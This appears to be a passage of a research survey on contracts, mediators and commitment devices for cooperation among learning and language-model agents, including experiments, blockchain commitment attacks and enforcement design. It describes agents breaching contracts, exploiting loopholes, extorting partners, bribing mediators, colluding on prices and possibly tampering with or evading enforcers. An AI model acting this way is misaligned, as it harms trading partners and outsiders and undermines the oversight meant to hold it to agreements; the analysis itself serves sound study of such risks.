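People can also change each other's incentives with binding promises of payment. In 1999, James Andreoni and Hal Varian had participants play a modified Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could first offer to pay the other for cooperating. In theory, selfish players will make offers that lead both to cooperate. The results were encouraging but only partly supported the mechanism, and participants' taste for cooperation and equality seemed to affect how they responded to offers.

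Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007) tested games in which adequate promises make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one too. For example, suppose a lone cooperator in the running Prisoner's Dilemma loses 1 instead of earning 0, and each player promises to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. Against a cooperator, a player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so the promise removes greed. Against a defector, it gets 0.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so some fear remains.

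Participants cooperated much more with transfers than without them. They cooperated most when the two promised transfers were equal, and they also cooperated more when the promises brought their final earnings closer together. A dislike of inequality explains the second result but not why equal promises worked best. Equal promises may be easier to recognise as a shared plan. That would matter for the theory of one-sided payments, where players may have many agreements to choose from.

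### Language models choose an institution

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same choice that Gürerk and colleagues gave people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with the same endowments and prices for reward and punishment as in the earlier experiment. The copies couldn't talk to each other, or recognise each other from one round to the next. The prompt explained the rules but gave no goal, whereas CoopEval told models to maximise points.

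Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributes. The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Free-riders in the table are agents that contributed at most 5 of their 20 tokens.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
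| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
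| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than the five reasoning models. In groups that became more cooperative, agents appealed to cooperation in their explanations 63 percentage points more often than in groups that became less cooperative. o1-mini once wrote that contributing 0 would maximise its own payoff in a community without sanctions. Nobody had told it to maximise anything, so its free-riding is harder to explain as obedience to the prompt.

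I am less convinced that reasoning itself was the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison mixes reasoning with other differences in training. Comparing the three versions of o3-mini isolates reasoning better, and their contributions rose with reasoning effort. However, the researchers ran the high-effort version only once, and its agents earned less than if nobody had contributed, because punishment destroyed so many tokens.

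The models also enforced cooperation differently from people. In the original human experiment, participants gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Rewards here are zero-sum gifts, so they waste nothing, but they don't directly penalize free-riding. A group that relies on them could therefore be easy for a determined free-rider to exploit. The experiment with models didn't test this, because every agent in a group was a copy of the same model.

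Later work has found little evidence that punishment helps language models cooperate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people in a public goods game with costly punishment. Punishment sustained cooperation among people, but it slightly reduced the models' contributions and produced no gain at any model size. The models also didn't retaliate, as the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next.

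Other researchers are adding more of the designs used in human experiments. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers, elections and punishments to groups of language models, and varies how visible the punishments are. One condition in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* tests whether agents in a marketplace will pay to punish defectors or leave it to others.

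### What selfish agents could reproduce

Some of the results from human experiments require only that players prefer higher earnings. Selfish learners could get stuck paying for a police force that punishes no one. They could also move to a community with sanctions once it paid better, as Gürerk's participants did after the first few rounds.

Getting a community to that point is harder, because somebody has to punish free-riders while punishing still loses money. As in Diplomacy, training would usually discourage selfish agents from punishing. People seem to punish partly out of anger or a sense of fairness. A designer could give agents a similar motive, as Kramár and colleagues did, or use automatic fines. People's preference for informal sanctions over an expensive formal scheme also depends on this willingness to punish, so selfish agents should choose the formal scheme even when it costs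 40% of the gain.

Language models are an intermediate case. They have learned from a lot of human writing about fairness, and GPT-4o contributed without being asked to, but the 2026 results suggest that they don't reliably punish in the way that supports cooperation among people.

Either fairness or repeated play could explain why people refuse to join partial organisations. Researchers could test which by training selfish agents in Kosfeld and colleagues' game. If the agents settled on three members and one free-rider, fairness would be the better explanation of why people hold out for four members. If the agents also learned to refuse until the fourth player joined, repeated play would be enough to explain the refusal.

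## How agents exploit contracts and commitments

An agent exploits a contract or other commitment device when it gains from the device's rules in a way that undermines the device's purpose. Most of the devices described so far are meant to let agents reach higher welfare than they otherwise could, without leaving any participant worse off.

### What counts as exploitation

Hard bargaining doesn't count as exploitation, because it affects only how the agents divide the gains. A selfish proposer can keep all the gains from a reward contract, but welfare still rises and the other agent is no worse off than if it had refused. The one-sided points contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* are also hard bargaining. The paper uses the label "power exploitation" for arguing that the partner needs the deal more, and reports this tactic in 17.5% of the Llama models' contracts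 and 54% of the other models'. Under the definition above, this is still bargaining, since a player that accepts poor terms can end up better off than it would have been without help.

In a breach, by contrast, the agent breaks the terms. The language-model agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* did this when convenient, and the paper warns that owners may encourage their agents to breach contracts for profit unless institutions make it costly. Better enforcement reduces breaches but doesn't stop an agent that profits while keeping to the rules. It can even help such an agent, because it makes threats as binding as promises.

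A commitment device can also fail because agents don't learn to use it, even if no agent exploits it. The chip-trading agents, for example, learned never to sign contracts, and none of them gained from this.

Some cases are harder to classify. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. A booking agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. If it chose the hotel at random and gained nothing, the contract would merely be incomplete. If training rewarded the agent for saving money, it might learn to book hotels in the wrong city whenever rooms there were cheaper, which would be exploitation even if the agent didn't intend to cheat.

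A fake committer accepts a deal, defects and then pays the agreed compensation. This behaviour falls between breach and exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, compensation of 2 would cover the partner's whole loss and leave the defector with only 1. If the compensation is much lower, the agent can defect with little penalty.

Total welfare doesn't always reveal exploitation either. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) considers two drivers at a crossing who follow random signals from a mediator. Each expects a payoff of about 4.3. If one driver bribes the mediator to always let it go first, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Their total payoff rises slightly, from 8.7 to 9, but the signals were supposed to share the right of way fairly. The victim would struggle to prove the bribery, because any single signal could have come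 up by chance.

### Extortion by the agent that commits first

Suppose one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can bind itself before the other acts. It commits to cooperate half the time if the other agent cooperates, and to defect if the other defects. If the other agent cooperates, it gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. It also gets 1 if it defects, so it gains nothing by refusing. When it cooperates, the first agent gets 2 or 3, an average of 2.5. If the first agent had promised to cooperate whenever the other did, both would have received 2. The threat therefore lowers their total payoff from 4 to 3.5.

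The first agent can make compliance strictly better by offering slightly more. If it promises to cooperate with probability p and the other agent complies, the other agent's expected payoff is 2p, the first agent's is 3 − p, and welfare is 3 + p. At p = 0.51, the other agent expects 1.02 and prefers to comply.

The other agent still does no worse than its outside option, as in a hard bargain, but this arrangement wastes welfare. The declaration can't transfer reward between the agents, so the first agent can increase its share only by defecting, and each defection reduces its partner's reward by twice as much as it raises its own. If the first agent could also demand a payment, it would do better to cooperate every time and charge 1, for a total reward of 3. Allowing payments would therefore turn this form of extortion into hard bargaining.

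A learning agent may be harder to extort than one that calculates its best reply. At p = 0.51, cooperating earns only 0.02 more per round than defecting, while the reward for cooperating varies between 0 and 2. A learner would probably need thousands of rounds to detect the difference, so the extorting agent would have to offer it more.

The advantage comes from committing first, and the other agent could have made the same demand if it had done so. If each agent binds itself to defect unless the other has already committed to cooperate, both defect and get a payoff of 1.

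### Why binding threats work

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) provides a general model of such commitments. A blockchain is a shared record that no single party controls. On some blockchains, anyone can deploy a smart contract, a public program that runs automatically and outside its creator's control. The model represents a game as a tree of possible moves. By deploying a contract, a player cuts off some of its own branches, and the other players can see that it will never take them. In this model, committing first is never a disadvantage, because a player can deploy a contract that cuts off nothing.

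A contract can also respond to contracts that other players deploy later, so the first player can punish a follower for making the wrong commitment. The model doesn't allow players to randomise, which rules out a promise to cooperate half the time, but a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma produces a similar result. The first player demands that the other bind itself to cooperate in all three rounds, and cooperates in two of them in return. The other player gets 4, compared with 3 if both always defected. The first gets 7, compared with 6 if both always cooperated, but total welfare is 11 instead of 12.

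Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call this a Stackelberg attack, after the economist who modelled a dominant firm that commits before its rival. The attacker needs a threat it can carry out and an outcome it prefers to the original one. The victim must prefer that outcome to the threat. In their simplest example, one player has a coin and the other can destroy them both. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because the other would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If the other can bind itself to do so unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), the same researchers give the familiar example of ransomware, which typically encrypts a victim's files and demands payment.

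Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make commitments, whatever order they commit in. They prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. The reverse isn't true. In one of their three-player games, no player can change the outcome as the only one able to commit, but an attack is possible when two can commit. A designer who tests a device with only one committing agent could therefore miss an attack. Resilience can be checked efficiently in two-player games where both players see all previous moves, but there is probably no efficient method for games in general.

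### Two escrow contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach compare two smart contracts that hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, to see how the rules affect resilience. Suppose a buyer values a digital item at 16 and agrees to pay 10, and each side deposits 4. Under the first contract, if the buyer disputes delivery, the code checks the item and the party at fault loses its deposit. In an honest sale, the buyer gains 6.

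The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. A false dispute costs the buyer its deposit but still leaves it a gain of 16 − 10 − 4 = 2. If the buyer refuses, it gets its money back and gains 0, so it complies.

The seller receives 10 whether or not the buyer makes the false dispute. The attack works in Landis and Schwartzbach's analysis because they assume that a player with two equally good options chooses the one that hurts others more. Under the definition above, this is sabotage and not exploitation. However, the seller could profit by using the same threat to demand an extra payment.

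A deposit above 6 would prevent the attack in this simplified version, because the buyer would prefer no sale to a false dispute. But in the full version the seller can also submit garbage, and Landis and Schwartzbach find that the attack then works with any deposit.

The second contract sends disputes to an arbiter that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the arbiter is wrong 5% of the time and each side stakes 10 in a dispute. A seller that forced the buyer to make a false dispute would expect 9 instead of 10, so it would do better with an honest sale. The buyer would also lose more from a false dispute than from not receiving the item, so it wouldn't give in to the threat.

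Other papers apply the same reasoning to different markets. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) constructs a toy market for popsicles in which one vendor's contract leaves the buyer with no gain. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) describes an exchange's asset suppliers using commitments and rival copies of the exchange against its governing body. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) finds that some participants could do better by cooperating with an attacker than by following the blockchain's rules. It assumes that the attacker commits first, and it does not determine which equilibria exist when everyone can commit.

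### Agreements at an outsider's expense

Agents can also use commitments to profit together at someone else's expense. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show how buyers could do this to an auctioneer. Suppose an auctioneer has two copies of an item, and three buyers value a copy at 30, 50 and 70. Normally, the buyers with valuations of 50 and 70 bid just above 30 and win.

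The buyer with the highest valuation can instead commit to bidding almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and to bidding as usual if they don't. If the others agree, it gets one copy nearly free and they draw lots for the second. The next table shows each party's expected gain, ignoring the tiny bids.

| | Ordinary auction | Buyer valuing a copy at 70 commits first | Buyer valuing a copy at 30 commits first |
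| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer with valuation 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Buyer with valuation 50 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Buyer with valuation 70 | 40 | 70 | 35 |
| Auctioneer | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 110 | 90 |

When the buyer with the highest valuation commits first, all three buyers gain and the auctioneer loses its revenue. The buyer with the lowest valuation has to threaten the other two, so it commits to bidding just above 50 unless they join the lottery. That bid would leave the buyer that values a copy at 70 paying about 50 and gaining only about 20, so that buyer accepts the lottery, though it would have gained more in the ordinary auction.

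The attack fails if the buyer with the middle valuation commits first. That buyer has no useful threat, and the buyer with the highest valuation prefers its gain of 40 in the ordinary auction to the 35 it would expect from the lottery.

In general, the attack works when valuations are fairly close together, and the first buyer can win over a few buyers with high valuations by promising each of them an item. If valuations are uniformly distributed and there are fewer than 1.53 buyers per item, the attack almost always works in large auctions.

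Many blockchains use similar auctions to allocate space for transactions. On Ethereum, buyers could avoid the tips but not the base fee. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest using lotteries when valuations are similar. Their results are theoretical and assume that buyers know each other's valuations.

Language-model agents have also reached agreements that could hurt outsiders. In Tewolde and colleagues' Traveler's Dilemma experiment, contracts and mediators helped two sellers avoid undercutting each other. The benchmark counts the higher payoffs as successful cooperation, which is reasonable because the game has no customers. In a real market, the same agreements would be price-fixing. The experiment shows that language models can write and accept such terms, but not that they would do so if customers had to pay the higher prices.

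Competing programs may be able to keep prices high without contracts. Sun and colleagues cite collusive pricing in online marketplaces and at petrol stations as examples of algorithms harming consumers. The simple Q-learners described earlier sometimes learned to cooperate without a binding agreement, and such cooperation would be collusion if they were competing sellers.

Agreements can also hurt players left out of them, as in the chip-giving game and O'Neill and colleagues' war game. Whether this is exploitation depends on whom the device was meant to serve. An alliance contract that helps its signatories win does what they intended, but the same contract would defeat the purpose of a platform designed to benefit all its users.

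### Which part of the device agents attack

An attacker can target the terms of an agreement, the outside option, the timing of commitments, how the device verifies behaviour, or third parties. The table also includes some cases of breach, since these depend on similar weaknesses.

| Part attacked | Case | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms | Booking a useless trip that satisfies every clause | Hypothetical example |
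| Terms | Defecting and then paying too little compensation or making a cheap apology | Evolutionary models |
| Terms | Staying out while a naive mediator contributes for the agents that delegated | Trained agents |
| Terms | Draining an investment fund through a gap in its code | Real attack in 2016 |
| Outside option | Giving up reward to weaken a partner before making it an offer | Theory |
| Outside option | Threatening to send the wrong item in an escrow sale | Theory |
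| Timing | Committing first to cooperate only half the time | Theory |
| Timing | Waiting until late in a Diplomacy game to break a deal | Agents with learned thresholds; a breach |
| Verification | Bribing a mediator or giving it false information | Predicted by Sun and colleagues |
| Verification | Breaking a commitment because the gain exceeds the penalty | Real blockchain loss of $20 million; a breach |
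| Outsiders | Replacing an auction with a nearly free lottery | Theory |
| Outsiders | Excluding a third player from chip trades | Trained agents |
| Outsiders | Agreeing on high prices | Language models, in a game without customers |

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. According to Landis and Schwartzbach, an attacker took about $60 million from it by exploiting a difference between what its code was supposed to do and what it did.

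Another agent could check the terms for such gaps before anyone signs. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes "formalizer agents" that would draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that the contract allows but the parties didn't intend. A mathematical proof can establish that a contract guarantees a stated condition, but the parties still have to decide whether that condition matches what they want.

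### What trained agents have done so far

Researchers have observed few cases of agents exploiting contracts and commitments. In Ivanov and colleagues' public goods game, agents could free-ride by not delegating to the naive mediator, which contributed on behalf of those that did. In Yang and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that could reward its partner defected while an ordinary learner cooperated. In both cases, agents used simple strategies to gain from a mechanism meant to support cooperation.

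The evidence from language models is harder to interpret. In CoopEval's public goods game, Qwen3-30B earned more under contracts than full cooperation would have given it, but its partners may simply have made mistakes that lowered their own payoffs.

Sun and colleagues say that existing work has demonstrated agents learning to propose contracts that keep nearly all the gains for themselves. They cite Christoffersen and colleagues, who derive this division in the proof of their theorem. The proof describes equilibrium behavior, not the observed behavior of trained agents. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete to commit first, for example by blocking others' messages so that the mediator never receives their commitments. They base this prediction on blockchains, where people and trading programs that see pending trades can profit by inserting their own just before or after them.

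None of the learning experiments described so far let an agent bind itself, without its partner's consent, to a strategy that depended on the partner's choice, so the agents could not discover the extortion that theory predicts. Designers also restricted the contract terms in many experiments, including those with MOCA. The fact that agents didn't exploit each other in more sophisticated ways is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't learn to.

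Agents that write their own contract terms have more ways to exploit them, but CT-Bench mainly pairs each model with a copy of itself in a two-player game. It leaves collusion, coalitions and agents with deliberately conflicting objectives to future work.

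## The outside enforcer: what the experiments assume and what capable agents change

The hope that contracts will help capable AI agents cooperate rests on three premises:

1. Contracts and similar devices raise welfare among learning agents.
2. People can provide the same enforcement outside the experiments.
3. Capable agents will neither escape the enforcer nor take control of it.

There is good evidence that these devices can raise welfare. Reward contracts and mediators increased total reward in games where selfish learners did badly, and contracts also helped language models. But the games were small, and the researchers often chose terms that suited those games. They also enforced the agreements themselves, so their results give little reason to believe that people could enforce such agreements elsewhere or that capable agents would respect the enforcement.

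### What enforces an agreement, and what it must observe

| Study | What enforces the agreement | What it must observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christoffersen and colleagues: reward contracts | Code that edits each agent's reward | Each event that the contract prices, such as the removal of waste, and which agent caused it |
| Hughes and colleagues: action contracts | Code that masks every action except the promised one | The agreed terms and whose turn it is |
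| Hughes and colleagues: contracts with a deadline | Code that subtracts 1 from an agent's reward | Whether the agent made the promised move in time |
| Ivanov and colleagues: mediators | A trained network that acts for the delegators | Who has delegated and what they observe; during training, every agent's observations and rewards |
| CT-Bench: natural-language contracts | A judge model, whose rulings the game carries out | The whole negotiation and the proposed move |
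| Kosfeld and colleagues: organisations of human players | A computer that takes the members' contributions | Who has joined |

Some of these enforcers have rough counterparts outside the laboratory, though one that edits rewards is harder to reproduce. A payment service can refuse transfers that an agreement rules out, much as a mask removes an action, but only if they go through that service. A broker who controls clients' accounts resembles a mediator. A language model could judge real disputes if it had a reliable record of what the parties agreed to and did.

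### Why a contract cannot edit a deployed agent's reward

If a contract subtracts 2 from an agent's reward each time it defects, training makes the agent defect less often. Once training ends, an agent usually acts on a fixed policy and receives no reward, so a contract has nothing to subtract from. Even if a company keeps training its agent, its trading partners can't change the reward, because the company controls it.

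Payments can still affect an agent that isn't learning. In CoopEval, the language models read about the payments and had instructions to maximise their points. The nearest equivalent for a deployed agent is a cost to its principal, the person or company it acts for. Such a cost affects the agent's behaviour only if its instructions or training lead it to avoid such costs.

The principal's money is the closest substitute for reward. Each party could put a deposit in escrow until both have kept their side of the agreement. If a breach would gain the principal $1,000 and the enforcer detects one breach in five, the deposit would have to exceed $5,000 to deter the breach, which may be more than a small firm can spare.

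A platform could instead deny access to an agent that breaks its agreements. This works only if the agent can't come back under another name. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity requires. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions. An intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when needed, such as for legal action.

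Identity binding could also support legal liability. AI agents aren't legal entities, so a court has to hold someone else responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest that a verified link could help show that an agent entered a contract on its principal's behalf.

All of these penalties fall on the principal, so they deter an agent only if it protects the principal's interests. If the agent pursues some other goal, the principal could retrain or replace it, but only after noticing the problem.

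### When contracts cannot distinguish situations

An enforcer also has to know when to impose a penalty. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that this requirement limits what contracts can achieve among selfish agents. In their model, a contract sorts situations into groups called cells. Its terms can vary between cells but not between situations in the same cell. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every situation it contains, and a contract with such a cell is called incomplete.

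An incomplete contract can produce as much welfare as a complete one. Suppose a courier agent can deliver a parcel worth 4 to the customer. Road costs the courier 1 on dry days and 2 on wet days, and rail costs 2 on dry days and 1 on wet days. A contract whose terms can't depend on the weather can't specify the cheaper route for each day. But if it fines the courier 3 for failing to deliver, the courier will deliver and, out of self-interest, choose the cheaper route.

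Huang and colleagues therefore add an assumption they call strict incontractibility. It holds if, under every permitted contract, there is some chance of a situation in which no welfare-maximising combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium. With it, they prove that under every permitted contract, even the best equilibrium among selfish agents falls short of maximum welfare on average. They call this shortfall the cooperation gap.

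The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumption, because if no welfare-maximising outcome is an equilibrium in some situation, the best equilibrium there must produce less than the maximum. The guaranteed loss can also be very small. Its lower bound is the probability of the least likely situation multiplied by the smallest possible shortfall from a suboptimal choice, so if these are 0.001 and 0.1, the guaranteed loss is only 0.0001. The practical question is how often the assumption holds and how much welfare agents lose when it does.

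Two further results in the paper identify conditions that make it hold in games where defection is dominant:

- An agent can defect and leave the same evidence as if it had cooperated. A contract based on that evidence must treat the agent the same way in both cases, so it defects.
- The agent's gain from defecting exceeds the largest reward or penalty that the contract can impose. The agent then defects even if the enforcer can see it.

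The theorem is compatible with Christoffersen and colleagues' welfare guarantee, which assumes that contracts can detect deviations and make large enough transfers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply under these assumptions, but they consider fully contractible settings unrealistic.

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who can forecast their possible payoffs may be able to write a contract in terms of those payoffs, without describing the situations that would produce them. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate. Other economists doubt these assumptions, partly because people have limited ability to plan. Capable AI agents might plan well enough to weaken that doubt, but better planning wouldn't help an enforcer detect a breach that left no evidence.

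### Hidden effort in matrix games

Huang and colleagues tested contracts in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt where each agent also chooses between high and low effort. A contract can depend on whether an agent cooperates, but not on its effort. Under their payoff formula, if a contract forces both agents to cooperate in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the rewards are:

| | Partner makes high effort | Partner makes low effort |
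| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent makes high effort** | 1.83, 1.83 | 1.58, 2 |
| **Agent makes low effort** | 2, 1.58 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Mutual high effort isn't an equilibrium, because either agent could get 2 by slacking. But if one agent slacks, the other does better with high effort. The best equilibrium therefore has one agent making high effort and the other slacking, for a welfare of 3.58. The maximum is 3.67, so the unavoidable loss from hidden effort is only 0.08.

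In the experiment, five language models each played against a copy of themselves. The researchers told them to maximise either their own payoff or the total payoff, or gave neither instruction. Each pair had no contract, an unenforced agreement in ordinary language, or an agreement that another model turned into code for the game to enforce. The table gives the average percentage of games in which a pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

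| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, neither | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, total payoff | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Stag Hunt, own payoff | 15.1% | 16.7% | 32.1% |
| Stag Hunt, neither | 28.1% | 94.4% | 82.4% |
| Stag Hunt, total payoff | 100.0% | 99.5% | 97.7% |

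With enforced code, agents told to maximise their own payoff cooperated 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% of the time in the Stag Hunt. But they often put in little effort, so they reached the best outcome much less often. In the original games, which had no choice of effort, the remaining gap was only 16 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

The percentages in the table exaggerate the loss of welfare, because they count a pair that gets 3.58 as a failure, just like a pair that defects. Selfish agents with enforced code earned 87% as much in the Stag Hunt as agents told to maximise the total without a contract, and 63% as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma is substantial, but much of it probably comes from bad contracts, continued defection and poor coordination. For instance, two copies of the same model have no easy way to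 settle which of them will slack.

Agents with neither instruction did at least as well with an unenforced agreement as with enforced code. Their own inclinations may not be the only reason, because a sample prompt told the agent to honour its commitment. Still, the result suggests that outside enforcement matters most when agents have selfish instructions.

### Sharing a lake

In a longer game called GovSimContract, five agents fish for up to 12 months from a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. In the basic version, the remaining stock doubles each month, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake refills every time and the group catches 600 tons in all.

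Replacing five selfish agents with five that aimed to maximise the group's catch raised the total by about 120 tons on average and kept the lake productive for about four months longer. In the basic version, an unenforced agreement raised the catch by about 32 tons, while enforced code lowered it by about 28 tons.

The code enforced the agreements, but agents set catch limits well below what the lake could sustain, then renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was provably inefficient. Reliable enforcement can therefore reduce welfare if agents write bad contracts and don't revise them.

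Another version varied the lake's growth at random to make the contract incomplete. Prosocial agents still did better than selfish ones, by about 109 tons. But if the agents don't know the growth rate before the contract's code can use it, this version tests how well they handle risk, not what happens when a contract can't use information the agents have.

The researchers also tested how much the expectation of enforcement matters, using one model, Grok 4.1 Fast. All agents received the same fixed agreement, but only some were told that the game would enforce it. In the original matrix games, agents who were told this broke the agreement 4% of the time, compared with 27% for those who were not. In the fishing game, the rates were 51% and 85%. An enforcer may therefore deter some agents without penalising them, but a capable agent might find out whether the threat is real.

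### Prosocial agents and their exposure to selfish ones

Huang and colleagues propose building prosocial agents, which value others' rewards as well as their own. Such an agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the total reward, where λ measures how prosocial it is. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the total by 1, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, it values its own reward twice as much as its partner's. The same ratio applies when agents keep two-thirds of their reward, the game's self-interest level, and exchange the rest.

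Prosociality can work where contracts can't, because an agent that wants a high group total has a reason to make an effort even if nobody can see it. The experiments support this less strongly than their scores suggest. Huang and colleagues made agents prosocial by telling them to maximise the group's total, and the matrix-game prompts listed all the payoffs, so a nearly perfect score mainly shows that the models could follow the instruction.

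In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosocial agent with λ above 1 cooperates even with a selfish partner, so it gets 0 while the partner gets 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one selfish agent can cause a collapse, and that it gains more than the others when it is the only one exploiting them. This gives companies a reason to deploy selfish agents. Against a prosocial partner, a selfish agent earns 3 and a prosocial one earns 2, so choosing which kind to deploy is itself a social dilemma.

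Huang and colleagues suggest protecting prosocial agents by letting agents inspect each other's source code before working together. An enforcer would then need to verify what an agent values, which may be no easier than verifying what it does. Inspecting a prompt is easy, but the owner could change it afterwards. Owners may also object to an agent that gives up their money whenever a stranger would gain more. Prosociality therefore seems more useful as a supplement to contracts than as a replacement, since it could encourage good behaviour that the enforcer can't observe.

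### Keeping the enforcer beyond the agents' reach

In most of the learning experiments, agents could not change the enforcer's code or records, so their compliance gives little evidence about what capable agents would do if they could interfere. An agent that can write and run code might be able to alter an enforcer that runs on the same system.

The best case for optimism is that people already use commitment devices in settings with strong incentives to cheat. Sun and colleagues argue for decentralised devices, such as smart contracts, which use cryptography and computer networks to reduce the need for a trusted operator. These systems have faced attackers with millions or billions of dollars at stake, a harder test than any of the learning experiments. AI agents can use them much as people do, and Chan and colleagues expect such software-based devices to be more useful in the short term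 than those that rely on physical threats or social norms.

Smart contracts work best when everything they depend on is already digital. A contract about the condition of a building, for example, needs a reliable source of information about it. An agent that can't alter the contract's code might bribe or deceive whoever supplies that information.

Cryptography can also verify that an agent is running the program it claims to run. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that existing methods could do this for networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network normally. Most deployed commitment devices instead monitor behaviour and punish breaches. This takes less computation, but fails when a single breach is worth more to the agent than avoiding the penalty.

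Chan and colleagues suggest several other forms of infrastructure. A certificate could show an agent's potential partners which tools it can use and how closely people supervise it. A rollback system could reverse a transaction if an independent party found that one agent had manipulated the other. But rollback couldn't reverse physical harm, and owners might supervise their agents less carefully if they expected someone else to undo mistakes.

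Certifiers can also fail without anyone attacking them. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't make the checks it claimed to make. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Capable agents that could choose their own certifier might likewise favour one that checked very little.

A principal can sometimes escape a commitment by switching off its agent. Chan and colleagues point out that this would defeat a commitment device that works by changing the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A deposit held elsewhere would remain in place after the shutdown.

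Most of these proposals are research directions rather than tested systems for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent infrastructure as less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour, which enforcement most depends on.

### Whether agents can learn to enforce agreements

The survey *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists reputation, trusted planners, contracts and hardware as commitment devices, and notes that each relies on some social infrastructure. Agents that learned to sanction each other could provide part of that infrastructure themselves.

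*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that forage for berries, one kind of which is poisonous. The poison takes effect only after a delay, so an agent has trouble connecting its lower rewards with the berry that caused them. Agents were better at learning to avoid the berry when others punished them for eating it, because the punishment came sooner than the poison's effects.

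Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised overall returns further. Köster and colleagues argue that this happened because pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow rules in general. Christoffersen and colleagues relied on a similar benefit of practice when they imposed random contracts during MOCA's first phase. However, Köster and colleagues supplied the rule that classified behaviour as acceptable or not, so their agents learned to enforce a norm but didn't choose it.

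Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had agents learn the classification as well. An agent can disapprove of a nearby agent by firing a punishing beam at it. Every agent can see a record of each opportunity to punish, which shows what the potential punisher observed and whether it fired. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. Each agent also has a built-in motive to punish in line with the group.

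This process amplifies patterns that arise by chance early in training. If a few agents happen to punish free-riding, others learn to expect disapproval of it and start punishing it too. In two complex social dilemmas, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free-riding and raised the average return. The agents didn't need access to each other's rewards or policies, which companies might want to keep private.

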